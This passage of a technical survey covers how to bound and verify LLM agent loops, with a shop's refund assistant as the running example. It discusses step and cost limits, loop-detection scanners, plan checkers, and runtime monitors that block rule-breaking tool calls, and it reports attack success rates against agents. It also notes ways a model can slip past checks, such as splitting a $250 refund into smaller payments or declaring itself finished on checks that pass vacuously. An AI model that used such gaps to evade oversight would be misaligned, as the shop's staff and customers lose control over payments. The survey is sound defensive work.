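Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that the halting problem applies to agent loops once the model has an external memory. On its own, a deterministic model with a bounded input is equivalent to a finite-state machine, though a 4,096-token input and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allow more than 10^19,000 possible inputs. Schuurmans connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a simple store of named values. In each round, a program fetches a prompt from the store, sends it to the model, extracts the assignments from the answer by pattern matching and saves them. The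 loop continues until the next instruction is "halt".

With the right prompts and no retraining of the model, this loop exactly simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any program given enough memory. The simulated machine has 15 states and two symbols, so at most 30 cases need checking to confirm that the model does its part correctly. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) extends the result to a model that has no external memory but can write an unlimited chain of intermediate text.

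An agent loop with unlimited memory can simulate any program, so a checker that decided halting for every such loop would also decide it for every program, which is impossible. A checker can still prove that many loops halt, as long as it is allowed to leave other cases undecided.

If the model is treated as adversarial, a refund loop without a limit can run forever, because the model can always make another call. Whether a particular model would stop by itself is undecidable, but this matters little for the shop because a step counter can end the loop either way.

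### Limits that multiply

Liu, whose survey of configuration files appeared earlier, also proves a termination theorem for a formal version of the agent loop. The body of the loop receives the current text and a way to call the loop again with the limit reduced by one. When the limit is zero, the loop returns its input unchanged. The theorem is that a loop with limit n stops after at most n iterations, provided every model call and tool call eventually returns.

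The proof assumes that the body calls the loop again at most once per round. An ordinary agent loop satisfies this, so the theorem holds for the refund assistant. But an agent that splits its task in two and hands each half to a copy of itself calls the loop twice per round, so a limit of n allows 2^n − 1 rounds. A limit of 3 allows 7 rounds, and a limit of 20 allows 1,048,575.

Liu's printed typing rules allow a body that calls itself twice, because they only require the body to turn one text-to-text function into another. The run still halts, because the calls never go more than 20 levels deep, but "at most n" is wrong as a limit on the total number of calls. Liu reports that a computer has checked the termination theorem. This is consistent with the example if the checked version limits the depth instead of the total, but the paper does not include that version, and Liu is postponing the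 release of the code until publication.

The cost theorem, which limits the total cost to n times the cost of the most expensive call, depends on the same assumption. In Liu's example, 20 rounds at $0.01 per call cost at most $0.20. If the body calls itself twice and makes one model call per round, the total cost under the same limit of 20 can reach $10,485.75.

Even for an ordinary loop, the figure is too low because a round usually contains both a model call and a tool call. Liu's test of the bound does count two calls per round, which gives a limit of 40 calls, or $0.40 at the same price. The research agent in that test used 15 calls. The bound also has to use the price of the longest call, since the model rereads a transcript that grows with every round.

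Limits on nested loops multiply. Suppose a shop's program lets a conversation run for ten customer messages and allows 20 tool calls to answer each one. Together, these limits allow 200 calls, or 600 if the program also tries each failing call up to three times. A developer who wants at most 20 calls per conversation needs one counter that all the loops share.

The unit that a framework's limit counts is also worth checking. According to a reply to nirgi in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, LangGraph's limit applies to supersteps, which are rounds in which several nodes can run at once. Twenty supersteps with five parallel model calls each make 100 calls.

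### Finding cycles that no limit covers

A limit is useful only if it covers the whole cycle. IAL-Scan, a tool from Hou and colleagues, checks this for cycles that can keep calling models or tools, or keep adding to the conversation.

IAL-Scan first builds a graph from a project's source code. The nodes are the parts relevant to a loop, such as the condition for repeating it, the expensive calls and the data that grows. The edges include ordinary control flow and function calls, as well as steps that a framework handles for the program, such as running a tool or passing the conversation to another agent.

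The tool then looks for strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another. Every cycle lies inside one of these groups. The search ignores exits and limits because they affect when a cycle stops, not whether one exists. It also drops cycles that involve no agent activity, no expensive calls and no growing data, as well as harmless ones such as code that reads a list page by page.

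For each remaining group, IAL-Scan finds the condition that decides whether the cycle repeats and checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's answer doesn't count, and neither does a limit on only part of the cycle. Suppose the refund assistant may make 20 calls per reply, and a second model reviews its replies and sends them back until it approves one. The call counter restarts with each reply and nothing limits the number of replies, so the total number of calls is unlimited.

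Hou and colleagues ran the tool on 6,549 public Python projects. The graph search found 340 candidates in 264 of them. The language model GPT-5.5 then examined the relevant code for each candidate and removed those that looked harmless or properly limited, leaving the 74 alerts mentioned earlier. Two of the researchers reviewed these by hand and confirmed 68, which came from 47 projects. The most common types were unlimited retries (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14). The six false alarms were real cycles, but a limit elsewhere covered them, such as a framework's default of three iterations.

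One confirmed case was in NVIDIA's ai-virtual-assistant, which calls a model in a loop with no retry limit. The loop ends only when the model returns text or a tool call. If the answer is empty, the code adds a message to the conversation asking for "a real output" and tries again, so each failed attempt makes the next call longer and more expensive. A limit on graph steps wouldn't help if the whole loop ran inside one step, but a retry counter would fix the problem.

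The language model in IAL-Scan can only remove candidate loops, not add them. Without it, a developer would have to read through 340 candidates to find the same 68 confirmed loops. But it can also remove real loops. When three other models were each used as the filter, they kept between 41 and 54 of the 68. This comparison favors GPT-5.5, the original filter, because the 68 are all loops that it had kept.

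IAL-Scan's precision was therefore 92%, but precision doesn't measure how many loops a tool misses. A tool that reported only one obvious loop would have a precision of 100%. To look for missed cases, Hou and colleagues reviewed 239 places in the same 264 projects that only two other methods, both based on language models, had flagged. They found seven more real loops. IAL-Scan had caught 68 of the 75 known loops in those projects, and its share would be lower if all three methods missed some. The paper describes no separate review of the 266 candidates that the filter removed, or of the 6,285 projects in which the graph search found nothing.

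### Letting a model decide when to stop

Most agent loops stop well before any limit, when the model answers without calling a tool. Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened so far, the model stops with probability at least p > 0. The chance that a run is still going after k steps is then at most (1 − p)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows, so a run ends with probability one. The expected length is the sum of these chances over k = 0, 1, 2, …, which is at most 1/p. If p is 0.1, the expected length is at most 10 steps, and at most about 0.5% of runs go beyond 50.

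No graph check can establish p, though, because the graph shows an arrow from the loop to the end but not how often the model takes it. An average from past runs isn't enough either, because p has to hold in every situation, including when the payment service is down and the model keeps trying the same refund. Suppose 99% of runs have an even chance of stopping at each step, while the other 1% never stop. The typical run takes about two steps, but the expected length is infinite. These probabilities can be estimated by fitting a Markov chain (a simple probabilistic model of how a system moves between states) to the logs, but this doesn't give a guaranteed minimum for situations that the logs don't contain.

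Some developers try to detect when more work is no longer useful. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, studied a loop in which one model drafts an answer and another criticizes it, for up to six rounds. The program converts each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far each draft is from the previous one. The loop stops if the distance is below 0.06 twice in a row.

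An earlier version of the project claimed a mathematical guarantee that the drafts would converge. Shrivastava withdrew that claim because nobody had shown that a model's revisions must get closer together. In the experiments, the distances between revisions shrank on average, but they fell steadily in only about 5% of runs. The proof that the loop stops now depends only on the six-round limit, which no setting can switch off.

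The rule saved money on 60 test questions, using 38% fewer tokens than running all six rounds, with almost no change in the average quality score. A fuller version that also had a model grade every draft used 129% more tokens than running all six rounds. A version that relied on the critic's approval averaged 6.0 rounds, so it saved nothing. The experiment used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and stronger critics may well behave differently.

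Returning the first draft took even less compute and scored slightly higher than returning the sixth, though the difference could be chance. Picking the highest-scoring draft for each question would have raised the average score from 0.670 to 0.785, but none of the stopping rules could identify that draft. Part of this gain is probably not real, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be inflated by noise.

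A model may also stop because it wrongly believes it has finished. Bhardwaj and colleagues point to an agent program that DeepSeek released in August 2026, whose documentation describes completion as "worker self-declaration". In their own design, the program marks a step as done only after the step passes a separate check that the agent can't edit. For the refund assistant, this check could look at the payment record and the sent mail. But Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks in their own published catalogue that passed even when the thing they were supposed to inspect was missing. For example, a check that "every refund on this order has the right amount" passes if the assistant never paid a refund.

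### Tools and people that don't answer

A step limit doesn't help if one step never ends. Liu's theorem assumes that every call returns, as do Bhardwaj and colleagues. Timeouts make this assumption true and also limit the total running time. For a fixed graph without repairs, *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) calculates that limit by multiplying each step's timeout by one more than its number of retries and adding the results. If the refund workflow's five automated steps each have a 60-second timeout and two retries, they take at most 15 minutes. The time for the remaining step, `ask_human`, depends on how quickly staff respond.

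The timeout has to interrupt a call that is already running. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their software checked the time limit only between attempts. One loop with a 120-second limit spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt, until an unrelated default stopped it. Their tests missed the problem because the demonstration program took about 0.4 seconds per attempt.

Enforcing the time limits showed that most were too short, a second mistake that had gone unnoticed because the limits had never taken effect. In 65 of the 69 loops, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, but a real agent took a median of 48 seconds for one attempt.

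An operation may continue after a timeout ends the program's wait for it. If `issue_refund` times out, the payment service may still pay the customer. The program has to check whether the payment went through, or repeat the request with the same idempotency key, before it treats the refund as failed.

No step limit covers the time a person takes to answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues exclude runs that are waiting for approval from their termination theorem. The shop can set a deadline, such as 24 hours, but it has to decide what happens if no one answers in time. Under rule R, silence can't count as approval, so a missed deadline must lead to `refused` or to a message telling the customer about the delay. The program also needs a rule for a "yes" that arrives after the deadline, when its run has already ended.

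### What a forced stop leaves half done

Stopping a run early can't break rule R or any other safety property that the run has obeyed so far. But it can break a requirement about what must happen next. If the refund loop reaches its limit between `issue_refund` and `send_reply`, the customer has the money but no explanation. If it stops between the approval and the payment, staff think the refund was paid when it wasn't.

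Frameworks don't necessarily handle termination for the developer. LangChain's *GRAPH RECURSION LIMIT* page warns that complex graphs may reach the default limit without being stuck in a loop, and suggests raising it. When an agent reaches the limit, the call raises an error and doesn't return the partial results, as nirgi noticed while looking for a way to stop the agent just before the limit.

Bhardwaj and colleagues set aside part of the time limit for a handover. With a ten-minute limit and a one-minute reserve, the agent stops work after nine minutes and uses the last minute to write down what it has done. If the handover fails, the run still stops at ten minutes.

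The refund assistant could do the same with calls. The model would get 19 of the 20, and ordinary code would reserve the last one for a standard message to the customer. The code would also give staff a list of approved refunds that the assistant hasn't paid. It should build that list from the approval and payment records, because the model's own list could be wrong after it has used up its 19 calls.

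## Checking plans that the model writes

In the plan-first arrangement, the model writes the whole plan before any tool runs, so a checker has a finite program to search, much like a workflow graph. A programmer writes a workflow once for all customers, but the model may write a new plan for every message. Nobody at the shop could read all the plans, so the check has to be automatic.

### Generate, check, revise

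A typical system works like this:

1. The model writes a plan.
2. A program translates the plan into a transition system.
3. A checker searches it for a run that breaks a rule.
4. If there is one, the program sends the witness back to the model, which revises the plan.
5. When a plan passes, the program executes it. If the model runs out of attempts, the program refuses the task or passes it to a person.

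*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a system close to this outline. The model writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, ordinary code turns the plan into a finite-state machine, and the model checker nuXmv tests it against rules in temporal logic. If the plan fails, the program describes the witness in plain English and asks the model for a repair. One example rule, which resembles rule R, forbids a security team's assistant from isolating a computer without approval. If a plan leaves out the approval, the checker finds the omission at once, whereas a check at the moment of isolation would find it only after the assistant had carried out a long investigation.

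Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 1042, and the model writes this plan:

```
order = look_up_order(1042)
if order.total > 100:
    answer = ask_human(1042, order.total)
issue_refund(1042, order.total)
send_reply("Your refund is on its way.")
```

The checker doesn't know the order's total or what staff will answer, so it tries every combination. It returns this witness: the total is $250, staff say no, and `issue_refund` pays $250. The plan asks for approval but ignores the answer. The model then revises it:

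```
order = look_up_order(1042)
refused = False
if order.total > 100:
    refused = (ask_human(1042, order.total) == "no")
if refused:
    send_reply("We can't refund this order.")
else:
    issue_refund(1042, order.total)
    send_reply("Your refund is on its way.")
```

This plan has three possible outcomes: a small refund, a large refund after a yes, and no refund after a no. All three comply with rule R, so the plan passes.

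A plan that only sends an apology would pass too, so CaMeLoT can also extract requirements from the user's request, such as an action the plan must include, and check them in the same way.

### Sequences, branches and loops

The simplest plan is a straight sequence of steps. It has only one path, so the checker follows it from start to end. But a straight sequence can't react to what happens. The plan "Look up order 1042, ask for approval, refund $250, reply" goes on to the refund even when staff refuse, which breaks rule R unless the program that executes the plan stops the run.

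A plan with branches can respond to the answer, but the checker has to cover every outcome. Loops are harder to check because the number of rounds may depend on data that isn't available yet. CaMeLoT's state machine allows either another round or an exit after each round, so a finite number of states covers any number of rounds.

This over-approximation can block safe plans, as Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a shop forbids refunds without a lookup, and a plan looks up every order on a list in one loop, then refunds them in a second loop. If the state machine allows the first loop to end before covering the whole list, the checker will report a refund without a lookup. This can't happen, because both loops go through the same list.

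In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the model writes plans as graphs with a condition on each branch. The program verifier Dafny tracks what must be true at each point, such as "the total is above $100", and keeps a record of earlier calls with their arguments and results. Rule R then becomes "for every refund above $100, there is an earlier call to `ask_human` about the same order that returned yes". This version covers the answer and the order number, which a search for visits to `ask_human` misses.

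In their airline example, a plan looks up a reservation, checks that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and cancels it. The airline's policy also requires a check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip, so the Dafny verifier rejects the plan. It also checks whether each call meets its tool's requirements and whether a run could get stuck at a point where no branch condition holds.

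### What a passed check guarantees

If a plan passes a sound check, every run of that plan obeys the stated rules, under three conditions.

The program has to execute exactly the plan that passed. In Soteria's default mode, a language model carries out the plan and may choose other tools, so the proof doesn't cover everything it might do. He and colleagues therefore add a monitor that blocks any call that would break a rule. (They also offer a strict mode that allows only the plan's own moves.)

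In tests on 207 tasks with four models, every Soteria run complied with the rules, while the alternatives reached at most 93% compliance. Soteria reached 100% because its monitor enforces the rules whether or not the plan passed its check. The plan helps the model complete tasks. Task success was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points higher than with the best alternative, partly because the model can look for another route in the plan after a call is blocked.

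Tool results also have to fall within the cases the checker considered. The revised refund plan passes because the description of `ask_human` lists two answers, yes and no. If the tool returns "timed out" instead, `refused` stays false and the shop pays $250 without approval. The plan would have been safer if it tested for "yes" instead of "no". Soteria compares each result with the tool's description and aborts the run if they don't match, which would stop this payment.

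If the plan asks a model to judge something, such as whether a photo shows a broken kettle, the checker also has to allow for either answer. Otherwise the proof depends on the model performing its task correctly, as the Lean proofs by Wang and colleagues do.

Finally, the program has to check any new plan that the model writes partway through a run, taking into account what has already happened. For rule R, ignoring an earlier approval only causes a false alarm. But suppose the shop also limits refunds to $2,000 a day. If the first plan refunded $1,500 and the checker starts from zero, it could accept a second plan that refunds another $1,500.

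### When the model also translates the plan

CaMeLoT and Soteria require plans in a formal notation, so ordinary code can translate them. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had the language model translate plans written in English. The model turned each fact into a true-or-false variable, each action into an update that happens only if the action's preconditions hold, and the order of the steps into a counter. It also wrote a temporal logic formula stating that the plan eventually reaches its goal. The model checker NuSMV then determined whether the plan was valid.

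The test used a simplified version of PlanBench, a planning benchmark, with these results:

| Model | Method | Correct verdicts | F1 | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Translate, then check | 95.9% | 96.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 | Judge directly | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Translate, then check | 52.1% | 51.5% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | Judge directly | 80.4% | 80.0% | 0% |

F1 combines precision, the share of accepted plans that are valid, with recall, the share of valid plans that the method accepts. Both F1 and the share of correct verdicts leave out plans that got no verdict, usually because the translation had errors. If those plans count as failures, GPT-5 with the checker was right about 89% of the time.

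Both models did better without the checker, and GPT-5 took only a third of the time. A model's own judgment carries no formal guarantee, as Ramani and colleagues point out, but the checker's guarantee applies only to the translated plan, and they found that some of GPT-5's translations passed without fully reflecting the original. The plans were also straight sequences, for which an exhaustive search is least useful. The formula tested whether a plan reaches its goal, not whether it ever does something forbidden.

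Requiring the model to write its plans in a formal notation avoids this translation, provided the model follows the notation. In *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark for planning under ordering constraints, OpenAI's o3 nearly always followed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did too in four of the five environments, but in the fifth, 70% to 81% of its plans did not map directly into the required form.

### Proving a filter instead of the plan

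*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) proves properties of a policy function that decides whether to allow each action, but does not check the plan. For the shop, this function could take an amount and an approval status, and return "allow" only if the amount is at most $100 or staff have approved it.

A language model turns a request in English into the function and the conditions it must meet. The system asks the user about anything ambiguous, or picks the most likely reading if no user is available. It then tests the function and passes it to Nagini, a verifier for Python, which tries to prove that the function's preconditions guarantee its postconditions. The system sends any failed tests or proofs back to the model for another attempt. This all happens before the agent starts work. During the run, the function checks each action before it takes effect, so the method also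 works for agent loops.

However, a language model fills in the function's arguments from the agent's text, so if it misreads the amount, an unapproved $250 refund could still go through.

On a benchmark of attacks on agents, between 50% and 64% of attacks succeeded on average against four undefended models, and none succeeded with VeriGuard. None succeeded either when Miculicich and colleagues instead asked a language model whether each action complied with the policy, but agents completed fewer of their tasks under this simpler defense. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, they completed 40.2%, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard. Miculicich and colleagues also added VeriGuard's components one at a time, and the attack success rate reached zero before they added the formal proof. The proof covers inputs that the benchmark didn't include, but these results don't show how much that matters.

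The experiments also show why a new plan needs its own check. When VeriGuard reported the broken rule to the agent and let it replan, but blocked nothing, 11.9% of attacks succeeded. When it also blocked the offending tool call, no attacks succeeded, and agents completed slightly more tasks.

### A correct proof of the wrong rule

All these methods need the rule in a formal language, and somebody has to translate it from English. Suppose the translation of rule R leaves out the order number and says only that "for every refund above $100, there is an earlier call to `ask_human` that returned yes". A customer returns two $250 kettles, one from order 1042 and one from order 1043. The model writes a plan that asks staff about order 1042 and, if they say yes, refunds both. The checker searches every branch and correctly reports that no run breaks the formula. The shop still pays $250 on order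 1043 without approval, and checking more plans against the same formula won't reveal the mistake.

Such slips also occur in published work, as with the release rule that allowed approval after deployment. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a policy requires that an incident ticket exist for all steps and be resolved or escalated before the assistant finishes. Their illustrative formula requires only that every open ticket eventually closes, so a plan that never opens a ticket satisfies it.

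Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck of the field. Their main evidence comes from one benchmark, *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), in which models translated English descriptions of a starting situation and a goal into PDDL, the standard language for planning problems. Only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the intended meaning, although over 90% were well formed. GPT-4o's output could be read by a PDDL parser 96.1% of the time and described a solvable problem 94.4% of the time, but described the right problem only 24.8% of the time. Anyone who checked only that a planner could find a solution would therefore have missed most of the errors.

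A different model, Gemma 2 27B, scored the 34.2% after extra training on the task. Both models date from 2024, and the benchmark covers three toy settings: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. Many of the errors came from adding object types that the supplied definitions didn't use, which is less worrying than misunderstanding the goal. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

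Newer models seem to do much better. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals, many written by people with no experience of PDDL. The models handled 92% to 96% correctly. Their task was easier than Planetarium's because they had to translate only the goal, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Half of the goals couldn't be expressed with the definitions supplied, and the right answer was to say so. Each model still wrote a formal goal for two to four of these 45. This kind of error is particularly dangerous in a safety rule, because the formula is valid and the checker accepts it.

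People can catch some of these errors. A model drafted the rules for He and colleagues, who then checked the policy clause by clause to make sure each enforceable rule about changing data had a formal counterpart. *VeriPlan* (2025) fits the user's requirements into a fixed set of temporal logic templates, then presents the result in plain language for the user to confirm.

Dantas and colleagues also suggest generating two translations and having a checker look for a run that satisfies one but not the other. For example, if staff approve order 1042 and the assistant refunds order 1043, the run satisfies only the version of rule R that omits the order number. An employee who can't read temporal logic can tell this run is wrong. The method fails if both translations contain the same mistake, and Dantas and colleagues say that nobody has studied it in full.

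Even a perfect translation of rule R may not give the shop what it wants. Rule R applies to each payment separately, so after the checker rejects an unapproved $250 refund, the model could revise the plan to pay $100, $100 and $50. The repair loop makes this more likely because the model receives feedback on exactly what to avoid. To prevent split refunds like this, the shop needs a rule about the total paid on each order.

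### How long a plan can be

Dantas and colleagues estimate that verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. The basis for this range is unclear. In one place they cite three systems, two of which check actions during the run, and in another they cite Ramani and colleagues, who report no such limit. The range is probably best read as the length of the tasks researchers have tried.

They say the limit exists because the number of states grows exponentially with plan length, and an agent has about 100,000 options at each step, one for each token the model can choose. This reasoning doesn't apply to a plan the model has already written, because that plan branches only where it tests a result. For rule R, the two facts that matter about an order (the refund's size and whether it was approved) have four combinations, so a 500-step plan for one order has at most 2,000 states. Ten orders tracked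 together would have over a million combinations at each step, but rule R treats each order separately, so the checker can run ten small searches instead.

Work from late 2026 also casts doubt on a fixed limit on the number of actions. In CaMeLoT, a loop over 1,000 messages needs no more states than a loop over three. Soteria lets a plan call smaller plans that have already passed their own checks. The verifier then uses only a description of what each smaller plan requires and guarantees, instead of searching that plan's steps again.

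For long tasks, the model's ability to write the plan in advance may matter more than the checker's capacity. An agent fixing a bug could plan in stages of a few steps, with a check before each stage. Rule R would hold throughout as long as each check includes the approvals from earlier stages. A rule that every refund must eventually be followed by a reply is harder to check this way, because the reply may belong to a stage that the model hasn't written yet.

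## Probabilistic model checking of agents

Most of the checks so far have a yes-or-no result. Without a guard, the refund loop fails its check because the model might pay $250 before asking anyone. The shop may still want to know whether this would happen in one run in ten or one in a million. Probabilistic model checking can calculate this rate if somebody supplies the probabilities.

### Markov chains and decision processes

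A Markov chain is a transition system with a probability on every move. The probabilities of the moves out of each state add up to 1 and depend only on that state.

Suppose the refund loop has a single working state. At each step it stops with probability 0.2, breaks rule R with probability 0.001 and otherwise continues, with probability 0.799. Let x be the chance that the run ever breaks the rule. It either does so at this step or continues and faces the same chance again:

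x = 0.001 + 0.799x

This gives x = 0.001/0.201, or about 0.5%. The answer depends on both the risk per step and how long runs last. If the loop stopped with probability 0.02 instead of 0.2, the chance would be 0.001/0.021, or about 4.8%. A chain with more states has one such equation per state, and the checker solves them together.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) adds limits on probability to temporal logic. The claim "the chance of ever reaching a violation is below 1%" becomes `P<0.01 [F violation]`, where `F` means "eventually". The example meets this limit but would not meet one of 0.1%. PRISM and Storm are two widely used checkers for such claims.

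A Markov decision process adds choices to a Markov chain. Each state has one or more available actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. For example, the language model may pick `ask_human`, after which staff say yes 90% of the time. A strategy, which most papers call a "policy", specifies which action to take in each state. Fixing a strategy turns the process into a Markov chain.

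If the model's strategy is unknown, the checker can compute the highest probability of a violation over all strategies. This analysis treats the model's choices as adversarial and assigns probabilities only to events the model doesn't control. For a $250 request, the highest probability of a violation is 100% without the guard and 0% with it.

### Asking the model in every state

The most direct way to find a language model's strategy is to prompt it for an action in every state it can reach. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) do this in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* for small simulated environments that a programmer has written as Markov decision processes. Their tool describes the starting state in a prompt, converts the model's answer into an action, and adds every state that action can lead to. It repeats this for each new state until there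 are none left. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability of a bad outcome.

In one environment, the model has to cross a frozen lake, a grid of 16 squares with four holes. A move goes in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. Four of the five small models tested had a 96% to 98% probability of falling into the water, compared with 18% for a program trained on the task by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in, but it also never reached the goal, because it could reach only four squares and the shortest route covers seven.

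The largest case, a simplified stock market, had 691 states and 1,899 transitions and took about 11 minutes. Querying the language model takes most of the time. With a small reasoning model, the 17-state lake took over four hours and the stock market reached the five-hour limit.

The results are exact, but only for one model with one prompt format and a fixed random seed, which makes the model always give the same answer to the same prompt. The prompt also has to contain all the information the model uses about the task. For the refund assistant, that includes the customer's message and the conversation so far, so there is no short list of states to check.

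### Following the likeliest tokens

A language model computes a probability for every next token. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, use these probabilities to build a Markov chain in which each state is the text written so far. Following every token would be impossible, so at each step they keep only the most likely tokens, stopping when the combined probability reaches a threshold such as 80% or the number of tokens reaches a cap such as 15. The remaining probability goes to a terminal state that the search doesn't explore further.

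The checked outputs were only 2 to 10 tokens long. The largest Markov chain, for five tokens from Mistral 7B, had about 260,000 states and took more than six hours to build and seven to check. In that chain, the model had a 3.65% chance of continuing "The player won because" with words leaning male and a 0.3% chance of continuing it with words leaning female.

These figures are lower bounds, because the unexplored text might also lean either way. If the search keeps 80% of the probability at each step, it covers only 33% of the total after five tokens, and less where the cap cuts the search off sooner. For the same reason, a result of zero doesn't show that an event is impossible.

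*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem by also reporting an upper bound, which includes all unexplored text because its outcome is unknown. The search always extends the most probable unfinished text, so the two bounds converge quickly. In a test of toxic language, it identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that samples whole answers, while running the model less often. On prompts about insecure code, 40% to 54% remained undecided, depending on the model.

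A single refund call would probably fit within the 32 tokens that Wadhwa and colleagues allow. A shop with access to the model's token probabilities could therefore bound the chance that the model's next output is an unapproved $250 refund. Companies that serve models over the internet often don't provide these probabilities in full. The bound would also apply to only one point in one conversation, and any change to the customer's message would require a new search.

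### Learning a chain from logs

If the model's probabilities aren't available, a developer can count what happened in past runs. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that turns each logged tool call into a move between states, updates a Markov decision process after every move, and periodically rechecks it with Storm. In an example based on RepairAgent, a program that fixes bugs, the agent follows a hypothesis with a code search 75% of the time and with a search for similar function calls the other 25%.

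Koohestani proposes using the maximum probability of success to predict whether the agent will fix the bug. But in a decision process, the maximum is calculated as if the agent made the best choice at every step, regardless of how it usually behaves, so it may be too optimistic. The paper is a proof of concept and doesn't measure whether its monitor makes agents safer.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) applies probabilistic model checking to a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o mini. The system describes each state with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It learns a Markov chain from 30 runs of each task, and the PRISM model checker calculates the chance of staying safe from each state. During a new run, the system intervenes when the chance for the current state falls below a threshold. It can stop the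 robot or add a warning to the model's prompt and let it reconsider.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warns below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stops below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |

With warnings, the unsafe rate fell by 65.37%. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also report that the monitor retained 80.4% of the original 59.38% task completion rate, so the robot completed about 47.7% of its tasks. Unlike a hard block, the warning is only text, so the model can ignore it.

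They also tested the method on Apollo, a self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. At one threshold, the monitor warned of a violation up to 38.66 seconds in advance, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At the threshold with no false alarms, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds in advance.

Thirty runs are too few for a formal guarantee. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate that certifying the household chains to within 10 percentage points, at 95% confidence, would take between 530 and 100,000 runs. With only 30 runs, the estimated probabilities can depend more on how a program handles moves that are missing from the log than on the log itself. Their program adds one to the count of every move that is possible in principle. If the log contains 20 visits to a state with four possible moves, a move that never occurred gets a probability of 1/24, or about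 4%. This is cautious for a household robot, but it would be useless for testing whether rule R fails in fewer than 1% of runs.

### When the facts in a rule are uncertain

Probabilities can also represent uncertainty about the facts a rule depends on. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) bounds the chance that a given sequence of tool calls breaks a rule when some of those facts are uncertain. It doesn't predict what the agent will do next.

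In one example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, merges the result with file B and tries to send it outside the company. File A is sensitive with probability 90% and file B with probability 20%, and the removal tool fails 10% of the time. If these events are independent, the chance of a leak is 27.2%. The worst case consistent with these probabilities is 10% + 20% = 30%, which occurs if the tool fails only when file A is sensitive and file B is sensitive only when the tool works. A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would stop this message only if it used the worst-case figure.

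The same issue arises if a model reads emails to decide whether staff approved a refund and misreads 2% of them. Reading each email twice would reduce the error rate to 0.04% only if the errors were independent, and both readings may fail on the same ambiguous email. Without evidence of independence, the safe figure is still 2%.

The exact worst case takes too long to compute when there are many facts, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster calculation that may overestimate the risk but never underestimates it. On 197 sequences of shell commands, this calculation took about a fifth of a second on average and caught every sequence whose worst-case risk exceeded the limit. With a limit of 20%, a method that assumed independence caught only 60% of those sequences. The tests used randomly generated probabilities and compared the results with the exact worst case, so they show that the approximation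 is good but don't measure how many real leaks it would prevent.

The guarantee assumes that the probability ranges for the facts are correct, that the rules accurately describe what each tool does to the data, and that the monitor observes every call. It also assumes that an attacker can't make the tools fail more often. On long runs, the bound can rise to 100% and become useless. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case chance that the result contains sensitive data is 100%, compared with 64% if the files are independent.

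### History, updates and attackers

A language model chooses its next step after reading the whole conversation, so its behavior can depend on parts of the run's history that a small set of states doesn't record. This omission affects some model-checking results more than others.

Suppose the shop has logged 10,000 completed runs with 50,000 steps in total, and 50 of the runs broke rule R. A chain with one working state then has a violation probability of 0.001 per step and a stopping probability of 0.199, which gives a 0.5% chance of ever breaking the rule. Dividing 50 by 10,000 gives the same answer, so the chain is unnecessary for this question. The two methods agree for a chain with any number of states if its probabilities are plain frequencies from completed runs, even when the next step depends on the whole history.

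A chain is more useful for questions about the middle of a run, but the risk there can depend on earlier events. Suppose all 50 violations came from the 250 runs in which staff had refused a refund. After a refusal, the risk is 20%, but the one-state chain still estimates it at 0.5%, so a monitor based on it wouldn't react. Adding "staff have refused" to the state fixes this. However, each added fact divides the same log among more states, leaving less data for each.

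In ProbGuard and AgentGuard, people choose the facts that define a state. *TriCEGAR* (2026) instead builds the states from logs, and *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to group similar actions and observations. Either method could miss a fact that matters. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical guarantee doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of states, however many runs they collect.

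A developer can test a chain by fitting it to half of the logs and comparing its predictions with the other half. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) did this for seven agent frameworks under controlled conditions, and all seven chains passed a test of how long runs take to succeed. The largest gap between the predicted and observed reliability curves was about 5 percentage points. That gap may be small enough for estimating how many tasks an agent will finish, but it's ten times the 0.5% risk in the refund example.

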